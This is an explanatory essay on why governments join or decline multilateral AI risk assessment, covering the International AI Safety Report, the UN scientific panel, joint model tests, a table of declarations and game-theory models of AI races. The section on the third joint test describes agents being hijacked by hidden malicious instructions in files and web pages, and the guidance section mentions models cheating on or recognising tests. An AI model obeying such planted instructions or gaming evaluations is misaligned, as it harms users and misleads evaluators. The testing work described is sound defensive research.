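# Why states decline to take part in multilateral AI safety risk assessment

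## What does it mean for states to assess AI risk together?

In multilateral AI risk assessment, several states work together to establish how dangerous artificial intelligence systems are. They do this through shared scientific reports, panels of experts and joint tests of AI models. An assessment sets out what the systems can do, what could go wrong and how sure anyone can be about it. Unlike treaties and regulation, it does not bind states or companies to act. Much of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Very few countries have companies that build them, so one country's absence can leave a large gap in an assessment. At a United Nations briefing in July 2026, the journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, put the United States' share of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters at 75%.

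Joint assessment of AI risk dates back to November 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and agreed to build a common evidence base. Some governments have since declined to join particular efforts. Reticence means unwillingness to take part, for whatever reason. A state underestimates the risk when its estimate is lower than the evidence available to it supports. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a reticent state is underestimating the risk or takes it seriously but stays out to protect its secrets, its lead or its freedom of action.

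### From a signature to a shared test

Signing a declaration demands the least of a state. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 recognised that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", and signing it required no staff or data. Backing a scientific report demands a little more, because the government lends its name to a text that other people will write. A state that nominates experts for a panel, or approves a list of them, also gives up some control, because an expert may endorse findings that their government dislikes. Joint testing demands the most. Institutes from several states run the same evaluation and compare methods and results, which takes skilled people and computing time, and may show the other institutes how well each one finds dangerous capabilities.

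This order reflects how much a state hands over. Political exposure can easily follow the reverse order, because a declaration carries a minister's signature and makes the news, while technicians run a joint test and report it in a long document that few politicians will read. So a government may refuse to sign a declaration but agree to a joint test, even though the test requires it to hand over more.

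### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which came out of the Bletchley summit, reviews the research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026, a year after the first. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior advisers, to reviewers from companies and civil society, and to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The 2026 edition lists 29 states as nominators, including China but not the United States, along with the European Union, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

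The advisory panel has limited power over the Report. Its members gave "technical feedback only", and the writers had full discretion over the content. Neither the Report nor the panel endorses any policy. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of the governments that supported it.

A government that "backs" the Report agrees that the exercise should exist, sends someone to comment on a draft, and lets its name appear in the front matter. This does not commit it to any of the findings. Britain also provides part of the secretariat through its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and its AI minister wrote a foreword. India's technology minister wrote one too, and devoted part of it to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. Evidently, a government can back the Report and still want the discussion to be about something other than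 risk.

A country's researchers and companies can still contribute when its government does not take part. The United States had no nominee on the panel for the 2026 edition, but researchers at Stanford, Harvard and MIT helped to write it, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among its reviewers.

### The UN Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader subject and a more formal basis. The UN General Assembly adopted its founding text, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel* quotes the resolution, which tasks the Panel with issuing "evidence-based scientific assessments" of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Panel runs no experiments. A draft from the month before adoption, the United Nations' *Terms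 of Reference and Modalities* (2025), limited the Panel to the non-military domain, which excludes the most secret part of the subject.

The Secretary-General looks for candidates and the General Assembly appoints them, so a state's own role is to approve or oppose the list. According to the Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*, the appointments must balance gender and geography, and the 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, disclose conflicts of interest, and elect co-chairs from both developed and developing countries. The members appointed in February 2026 come from 37 countries, which leaves more than 150 of the UN's 193 member states without a national on the Panel. Not having a national on the Panel doesn't by itself make a state reticent.

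The members elected Bengio and Ressa, so Bengio now leads both scientific bodies. At the July 2026 briefing, they presented a preliminary report written in about a month and a half. The report makes no recommendations. When a reporter asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release, Bengio replied that making recommendations was not its role. He later added that recommendations would politicise the work and damage the Panel's ability to supply evidence. Policy is left to a separate annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session was due to take place in Geneva the following week.

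Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the report includes only what remained after negotiation among 40 people. It is therefore useful for learning what nearly everyone accepts, but a poor guide to the worst outcomes that a competent scientist might reasonably fear.

### The Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science handles testing. It began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies with the technical staff to examine advanced models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

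China and India are not members of the network. Germany and Italy have no seats of their own, although both signed the founding statement in Seoul in May 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the US government announced that September that Kenya would be the last member for the time being. States are therefore sometimes absent because no place is open to them, and counting every absence as a refusal would overstate how many states have refused.

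The founding statement created few duties. It listed things that cooperation "may include", such as coordinating research and developing evaluations together, and left the members to work out the rest. CSIS warned at the time that even this would require staff time, capacity and possibly money.

### A joint test in detail

The Network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, tried out methods on a single open model, Llama 3.1 405B. The American institute took part, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses it. The second exercise dealt with safety across languages. The third, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested AI agents, which are models that plan, call software tools and carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. The paper lists every member except the United States as a participant.

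Singapore led one half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its institute ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, on two models. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file or web page with a hidden malicious instruction. The rest were innocent but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contains a password. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data could move. Two other models judged the results, and human annotators from the participating institutes checked them.

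The better agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average across languages and the weaker one about 23%. In the earlier exercise, which tested conversation instead of agents, the best pass rates reached about 99%. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not operate the tools, so the better agent did not necessarily do harm in the 54% of cases it failed. Each model was run once in each language, and a difference of two percentage points comes to about three tasks. The model judges disagreed with the humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually too lenient.

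The most useful finding came from Canada, which handled the Farsi testing. One model seemed harder to hijack with hidden instructions in Farsi than in English. The Canadian annotators concluded that the models were less able to use the tools in Farsi, so the models often started the harmful action but failed to finish it. The annotators expect safety in Farsi to decline as the models improve. An institute without Farsi speakers could have concluded from the same scores that the model was safer in Farsi.

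UK AISI led the other half, on hacking skills. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two openly released models on two public sets of security puzzles, with ten attempts per task. They then varied one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference, and doubling the models' limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes) produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment mattered more. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong file name, and that error alone caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A government that ran this test alone and trusted the score might have underestimated the models.

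UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* states that the exercise was mainly about testing methods and that the scores were secondary. The participants shared tasks, translations, annotation guides, settings and results. They withheld the names of the models, which appear only as letters from A to F, so readers can learn a good deal about how to test an agent but not which products did poorly. The exercise involved no unreleased frontier models or weapons data.

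Deeper cooperation would raise harder questions about what to share. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that these two institutes, which have frontier companies in their countries, should share some categories of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, proposes withholding weapons-related test questions and methods for defeating safeguards from the public, but says evaluators could share the methods securely with trusted parties such as the Network's members. If that becomes normal, a state outside the Network will miss information that it cannot find online later.

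### What the members have agreed on

In July 2026 the Network (NAAIMES) completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises third-party evaluators, who test models built by others, on tests that a computer can grade. Evaluators should first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They should then adjust prompts and settings until the model shows what it can do, since default settings may hide an ability. As a starting point, they can use 70% to 80% of the questions for this tuning and keep the rest unseen until the final score. They should also check machine graders against human ones, report the uncertainty, and read the transcripts for signs that the model cheated or recognised the test.

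The document's omissions matter more here. It leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do harm. It also leaves out how to interpret results, and a score on a set of biology questions becomes an estimate of danger only once somebody interprets it. The ten members have agreed on how to take one kind of measurement, and a government can endorse that while holding almost any view of how large the risk is.

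### Three different refusals

A state can decline to be bound, to endorse or to find out, and these are three different acts. It declines to be bound when it rejects a rule that would limit what it or its companies may do. It declines to endorse when it withholds its formal support from a text or a body. It declines to find out when it does not seek evidence about AI risk, either alone or with others.

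The Report, the Panel and the Network impose no rules, so a state that declines to take part is not, strictly, refusing to be bound. But a wary government could reply that findings can later become rules. CSIS pointed out in 2024 that the EU's AI Office might draw on the Network's work when it wrote its code of practice for frontier developers, nearly all of them American. That is a fair reason to worry about what an assessment might lead to, but it doesn't affect whether the assessment is correct.

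A refusal to endorse is weak evidence of what a government knows, because the Report and the Panel's findings are public. Any ministry can read them without having contributed, which economists call free riding. A refusal to find out would be the most direct sign that a state underestimates the risk, but it is also the hardest to observe, because a state can skip every joint exercise and test the same models at home. The United States, for example, was not listed as a participant in the third exercise, but the hacking half used two puzzle sets, one of them in a version built by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models. Its absence from the list therefore does not show that it had no interest in finding out.

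## Which states have declined, and what did they decline?

Between February 2025 and November 2026, the United States declined most offers to assess AI risk with other states or to join declarations about it. Other states often declined the same offers. Britain also stayed out of the Paris declaration, China also did not sign the military text, and France was not among the signatories of a call for stronger oversight seven weeks before Paris hosted a similar one.

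The table lists nine offers by date. Five of them are declarations, which commit a government to agreed wording but not to any study of risk. The fourth column includes both states that refused outright and states whose names are missing, because the public record often doesn't distinguish them.

| Date | What was offered | Form of participation | Who declined or stayed out | Who joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
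| February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signature | US, UK | 58 countries at first, about 61 later, including China and India |
| 26 August 2025 | General Assembly resolution creating the UN Scientific Panel | Consent without a vote | Nobody | The Assembly, by consensus |
| February 2026 | Second International AI Safety Report | Nominating an adviser and lending the state's name | US, after commenting on drafts | 29 states, including China, India and the UK |
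| February 2026 | A Coruña principles on military AI | Signature | 50 of the 85 countries attending, including the US and China | 35 countries, including the UK, France, Germany and South Korea |
| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the UN Scientific Panel's 40 members | Recorded vote | Against: US, Paraguay. Abstaining: Tunisia, Ukraine | 117 states, including China and Russia |
| February 2026 | Delhi summit declaration | Signature | Neither the US nor China | 86 states, including both |
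| 6–7 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | Attendance | Nobody outright; the US took part at working level | All 193 UN member states |
| 21 September 2026 | Finnish-Norwegian call for control of frontier models | Endorsement by a leader or minister | US, China, UK, France and India not on the list | 20 countries and the President of the European Commission |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Signature | US, UK, Japan and Sierra Leone took part but did not sign; China did not sign | France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain |

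### The first gap was China's

China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, according to Computer Weekly's list of signatories. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers agreed that "severe risks could be posed" by frontier AI that helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons. The UK government named 27 countries and the European Union as signatories of that statement, including the United States and India but not China. The United States was also still helping to set up the Network at that point, so in mid-2024 China seemed the more reluctant of the two.

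### Paris and New York, 2025

The American position changed publicly at the Paris summit of February 2025, where the United States and Britain did not sign the closing statement. Fifty-eight countries signed it on the day, including China and India, which had co-organised the event, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). Climate Action later counted 61, plus the EU and the African Union Commission, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* listed 64 signatories.

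Little of the text was about risk. The signatories asked for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe, and warned against market concentration. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they named three principles for their work: science, "solutions" built around open AI models, and policy standards. A government could refuse to sign the text and still want to know how dangerous AI systems are.

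Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration. Reuters reported that Washington gave no immediate reason, while a spokesperson for Keir Starmer, the prime minister at the time, said that Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest. A British spokesperson also complained that the declaration offered too little of practical use on global governance. That complaint is hardly an argument against joint assessment, and Britain went on to provide part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report.

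Six months later the General Assembly created the UN Scientific Panel, and no state asked for a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the "consensus" on the resolution. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The text passed by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions and the United States casting the only vote against. Since the United States was willing to oppose that text alone, it could easily have broken the consensus on the Panel too. That it didn't shows only that it did not yet think the Panel was worth opposing, not that it liked the idea.

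### Four decisions in one month

February 2026 brought four of the nine decisions, and the United States declined three of them.

The United States gave up its seat on the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*. A July 2025 notice on the UK government's pages for the report listed the American nominee as Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department. The February 2026 edition lists every one of the 30 countries in that notice except the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier versions and then declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not answer a request for comment, and it remains unclear whether officials disliked the content or the decision was part of a wider retreat from international agreements. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January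 2026.

This is a refusal to endorse and not a refusal to find out, because officials who comment on drafts have presumably read them.

A missing nominee on the same July 2025 list is not reliable evidence of reluctance. The entries for Australia and the Philippines read "Awaiting nomination", but both had joined by the time the Report came out.

The summit in A Coruña, Spain, dealt with military AI, which the UN Scientific Panel does not cover. Asia Financial reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a non-binding text of 20 principles. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encouraged clear chains of command, and agreed to share information about national oversight where security allowed. They also stressed risk assessment and testing, but said each military should do its own, so the text offered no joint assessment for countries to join or refuse.

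Fifty countries, a majority of those attending, declined to sign, including the United States and China. Several delegates said that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign anything together. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies than before. The United States had earlier endorsed a vaguer "blueprint for action", along with about 60 other countries.

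Both powers take part in some talks on military AI, including the 2025 UN talks on autonomous weapons described in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). In those talks, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the definition of the weapons. Most other states wanted to delete it, partly because they feared it would create a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage objects. A state that worries about where a process might lead can therefore take part and argue for a narrower subject, in which case a list of refusals will not include it.

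The clearest refusal came on 12 February, when the General Assembly voted on the 40 proposed members of the UN's artificial intelligence panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, 2 against (Paraguay and the United States) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The Assembly voted only because the United States asked it to. The US representative objected on grounds of sovereignty and said that the UN was exceeding its mandate. The Panel had existed since August, so the vote concerned only its membership. Rejecting the list would have left the Panel without members but would not have repealed the resolution that created it.

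Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it objected to the expert nominated by Russia, whom Ukraine's delegate linked to a large state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so he could not reject one name. Ukraine also associated itself with a statement by the EU and others that welcomed the Panel. Grouping it with the United States and Paraguay as states that did not vote yes would be accurate but misleading about its view of the Panel. The UN's account records no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia for their votes.

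Another 72 of the Assembly's 193 members do not appear in the tally. This is weak evidence of their views, because a delegation may be absent for ordinary reasons, and a state that falls two years behind on its UN dues loses its vote.

The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists two Americans on the Panel, although the United States voted against it: Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, retired from the University of Colorado. China, which voted in favour, also has two members. At the same meeting, and without a vote, the Assembly appointed another American, Paul Hanna, to the Joint Inspection Unit, which provides independent external oversight of the UN system.

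Some of the states in favour also made requests. Britain's delegate urged the new members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish those procedures. China's delegate wanted the Panel to treat as a "core issue" capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack AI expertise and equipment.

Later that month the United States and China both signed the declaration of the AI summit in Delhi. UNN's *86 countries signed a declaration on "safe" artificial intelligence* describes a text of voluntary, non-binding initiatives, which critics found too general to protect the public. The signatories called safe AI fundamental to building trust and gaining the economic benefits, but they did not commit to running tests or sharing findings. About ten days after voting against the Panel's members, Washington was still willing to sign a multilateral document that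 used the word "safe". The signature shows little more than that, because a government that thought the risks were trivial could have signed the same text.

### Geneva, New York and Paris, July to November 2026

The Global Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN member states. The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and the protection of liberty. The American delegation had called this dialogue an overreach too in February, so attending was a partial step back from that objection.

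The rank of a state's representative is weak evidence of its interest in AI governance. Roberto Viola, who gave the EU's statement in Geneva, is a director-general at the European Commission, so he is also an official rather than a politician. Nobody takes this as a sign that the EU is indifferent to AI governance.

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal that asked for much more. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders and ministers want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when a model passes a set level of capability. The call is not binding,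 but a leader who endorses it accepts that binding rules should probably follow.

The signatories come from 20 countries and include Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as President of the European Commission. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France are missing. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* mentions that senior US and Chinese officials had pledged further talks with each other on AI safety the day before.

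Of the Network's ten members, Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU endorsed the call, while France, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States did not. Yet all of those five except the United States appear among the participants in the Network's third joint test, so four governments left a declaration about testing unsigned while their own institutes were doing joint tests. Some may have disliked the idea of a new UN institution, and others may just not have got round to endorsing the call, which is still open.

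France, for instance, did not stay out of multilateral AI safety efforts altogether. On 9 November, Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 people, mostly by video, and six states signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Stanciuc reports that ten AI companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic joined the discussion. China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part.

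Of the five declarations, the Paris Declaration comes nearest to joint assessment. According to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), the signatories agreed to develop a common framework for assessing risks, with shared technical standards for comparing the safety of different models. They also promised to publish non-sensitive results and warn each other about serious incidents. They state that no single actor "can solely manage all these risks" (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

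Arab48 also lists who attended the meeting, so those who declined can be distinguished from those who were absent. Besides the French hosts and Bessent, the leaders of eight countries took part: Canada, Norway, the Netherlands, Finland, Bahrain, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Four of these ten governments left without signing. The EU sent no official representative, although von der Leyen had endorsed the September call and the EU has its own AI law.

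Britain and Japan sounded favourable afterwards. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered UK AISI's expertise and intended to make AI a priority of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. This may explain why Japan has not signed, though she did not say so. The Paris Call remains open, so it is safer to say that all four governments have not signed than that they refused.

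### States with no offer to refuse

A state can decline only what it has been offered. Any government can still join the September call and the Paris Call, but the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel has seats only for the 30 countries that Britain invited to Bletchley, plus the EU, the UN and the OECD. The other 163 UN member states had no seat to decline. Of the 30 countries, only the United States gave up its seat.

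The Network has even fewer members. It grew out of a leaders' session in Seoul in May 2024, after which ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. The UK government said members would share information about models and their risks and monitor particular incidents.

China was not among those ten countries, and it is unclear whether anyone invited it then or later. The Network's mission statement, ISED Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, describes the Network as a forum for technical expertise "from around the world", which excludes no country in principle. But the founders were the United States and governments that are mostly its allies or partners, and sharing information about models would have made Chinese membership awkward for several of them. Until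 evidence of an invitation appears, China's absence from the joint tests belongs under exclusion or "unknown" rather than refusal.

China has not avoided joint evaluation altogether, either. Tanner and colleagues report that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative at a UN-backed summit in Geneva in July 2026, asking organisations worldwide to pool their methods and benchmarks for evaluating models. In Shanghai later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. That body is a venue for general cooperation and has not yet carried out any assessments.

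India's position is hard to explain. It signed the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts, hosted the Delhi summit, and nominated Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras to the Report's advisory panel. But it did not sign the statement of intent behind the Network and has no seat there. No invitation or refusal is on record for India either. It has also not joined the September call or the Paris Call. Both are open, so staying out of them is India's own choice for now.

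### Who declines what

No state in this record has declined every offer, but the United States comes closest. Of the nine offers, it signed one, the Delhi declaration, allowed another to pass in August 2025, and attended a third in Geneva. It did not put its name to the other six. It has also declined more forms of participation than any other state: signing declarations, backing a scientific report and approving a panel's members. It is still a member of the Network but missed the third joint test.

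The United States does sign multilateral texts on AI when it leads the effort. On 15 November 2026, six days after the Paris Call, it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine other countries, including India, Britain and Japan. IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) describes an agreement to protect the technology and supply chains behind AI from theft, disruption and hostile control. The signatories proposed a working group on AI security and resilience, but the text is mainly about protecting that technology and those supply chains from rivals, and much less about what AI itself might do. A dislike of signing agreements with other governments therefore can't by itself explain Washington's reticence.

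China is more selective. It nominated an adviser to the International AI Safety Report, voted for the UN Panel's members, and signed the two broadest declarations, in Paris in 2025 and in Delhi. It did not sign the texts on military AI, mandatory testing or independent evaluation of the most advanced models. On this record, China accepts assessments that synthesise published research but does not sign texts that could lead to outsiders examining its models or weapons.

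Britain has left three declarations unsigned, yet it helps to run the Report and led half of the latest joint test. Signatures are a poor measure of how seriously a government takes AI risk, since counting them would rank Britain well below Bahrain.

Governments decline declarations more often than other forms of participation, and the United States and China have generally both stayed out of the more specific ones. Both accepted Delhi's general language, but neither accepted the principles in A Coruña, the September call or the Paris Call. The number of signatories also falls across these four texts, from 86 to 35 to 20 to 6, but this is weak evidence because the hosts invited different groups and the last two lists can still grow. The United States also refused the Paris statement of 2025 even though it was vague, so something other than the strictness of the wording must have mattered.

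States rarely refuse expert assessment openly. Only one state is on record as withdrawing its backing from the Report, and only two as voting against the Panel's members. There is hardly any public record of states refusing joint testing, because few have an institute that could take part, and members don't have to announce that they are skipping an exercise.

The most direct obstruction of testing was the Trump administration's temporary block on American AI companies giving UK AISI early access to their models for safety tests. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the administration lifted the block on 11 October 2026. The block is not in the table because it was not a response to an invitation.

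## What could a state lose to its rivals by taking part?

A state that joins an assessment could fall behind its rivals in the race to build frontier models, or reveal secrets to them. Either prospect can keep a government away even if it thinks advanced AI is extremely dangerous. States may also expect losses that have nothing to do with rivals, such as the staff an institute has to lend or trouble for a minister at home.

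### Relative gains

A state's relative gains are how much more or less it gains than a rival. Suppose a joint test makes American and Chinese models equally safer, but also teaches Chinese developers a technique that saves them six months. The United States is then safer, but its lead over China has shrunk. A government that cares mainly about its lead will decline to take part on those terms.

Two standard games from game theory describe the problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. In an assurance game, each side wants to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects, so the outcome depends on trust.

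*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which a change of belief turns one game into the other. Two states compete to develop an AI that would greatly outperform people at nearly all economically relevant work. Each state can pause, which carries no risk in the model, or race, which brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins. A state that wins safely gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe lowers both states' payoffs by C. Another parameter, σ, sets how uncertain the technology is and therefore how much luck matters.

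Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with little luck (σ = 0.1). Let C = 1, which means that a catastrophe is as much worse than defeat as defeat is worse than victory. The model's formulas then give these payoffs, with state A's first:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
| **A races** | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

If B pauses, A gets 0.57 by racing and 0.50 by pausing. If B races, A gets 0.28 by racing and 0.06 by pausing. A therefore races in either case, and so does B. They end up with 0.28 each when they could have had 0.50 each if both had paused, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

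Now let the catastrophe cost four times as much (C = 4) and leave the rest alone:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.31, 0.20 |
| **A races** | 0.20, −0.31 | −0.18, −0.18 |

A and B are now in an assurance game. If B pauses, A does better by pausing too, with a payoff of 0.50 instead of the 0.20 it would get from racing. But A still prefers to race if B does, because pausing would give up most of its chance of winning without protecting it from a catastrophe caused by B.

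With these settings, the switch comes when C passes about 1.6. Above about 8.9, each state does best to pause whatever the other does. The threshold for the switch also depends on other beliefs. It falls to about 0.3 if the loser of a safe race keeps half the prize, and to about 0.8 if σ doubles. Two governments can therefore agree on the 15% and still be playing different games, because one of them thinks coming second would be tolerable.

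Even in an assurance game, a state should pause only if it is sure enough that its rival will pause too. At C = 2, it must put the chance of that at 79% or more, while at C = 4, 31% is enough. A joint assessment could help because each government would see that the other had looked at the same evidence.

The model also shows why a state's behaviour is poor evidence of what it believes about the risk. The state in the first table accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe and races. A state that wrongly thought the chance was close to zero would also race, and an outsider would see no difference between them.

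*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the claim that the real situation is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that supporters of this claim may overestimate what the winner gets, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. A model in which both sides choose once, at the same moment, cannot represent that second effect. If the effect is large, a state that holds back loses less than the first table implies.

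### What happens when rivals learn more

In the tables above, both states know how they compare. A joint assessment could change what they know. The best-known result on this point, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is that the danger can rise when competitors learn about each other's capabilities, or even about their own.

In the model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and an upper limit, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. Enmity ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

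For two teams with maximum enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, but a weak team wins only if the other team is weak too. With full information, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak.

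The result does not always hold. With enmity and μ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when everything is public. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can damage trust, which the teams would need for any agreement.

The assumption that the best team is certain to win strongly affects the results. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces it with a contest between two states in which the weaker one can win by luck. A number called decisiveness, m, determines how much a small lead improves the odds. In this model, more public information leads the states to compete less if it reveals a wide gap between them, but to cut corners on safety if the gap is narrow.

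Which effect is stronger depends on m. In the plotted case, with high enmity (0.9) and μ = 1.44, public information becomes more dangerous than private information only when m exceeds 6. At that point a lead of 0.1 wins only about 65% of the time. As in the older model, not knowing one's own capability is never more dangerous than knowing it, but no government with a serious AI industry is that ignorant.

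Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the pattern with four historical cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its missile production without proving its claims, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Sputnik, in contrast, was a public demonstration between close rivals, and it set off the Space Race. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons and provoked no race. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty know they are far behind the nuclear powers, so they don't try to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues did not draw these cases from a full list of technology races, so the cases fit the model but don't test it.

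The missile case most favours joint assessment, because a trustworthy party who could have counted the Soviet missiles might have prevented a good part of the build-up.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technologies, gives a leader a better reason for caution. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use a dangerous technology unless it catches up with the leader. A leader that believes this may withhold anything that would help a rival catch up, for safety as well as advantage.

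This work is hard to apply to a real invitation for two reasons. The models measure the danger to everyone, while a government deciding whether to join asks what it will lose itself. The models also set what each state knows, although Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real states can choose what to disclose. A state may hide its progress because even a proof of concept could draw competitors in, or show it off to discourage them, as both superpowers did with their hydrogen bomb tests in 1952 and 1953.

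More importantly, the information in these models is about capability. The models assume that all the players already know how dangerous the technology is at a given level of safety. Much of what an AI risk assessment produces is evidence about that danger, which the warning in *Racing to the Precipice* doesn't cover. A test of an unreleased frontier AI system would supply both kinds of information, because a high score on a hacking test is evidence of both danger and capability.

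### When self-interest favours a pause

In the 2026 model, evidence about the hazard affects states' estimates of C, the cost of a catastrophe. If states come to believe that C is high enough, a mutual pause becomes stable, and Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest. This result assumes two players who each choose once, either to pause or to race, and who know that they both attach the same cost to a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would make a pause stable in fewer cases, and that uncertainty about who is ahead would make it stable in more, but they have not modelled either change.

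The 15% is also a choice, based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more. The same figure determines how much speed a state gains by racing, so a state in this model cannot race more safely at the same pace.

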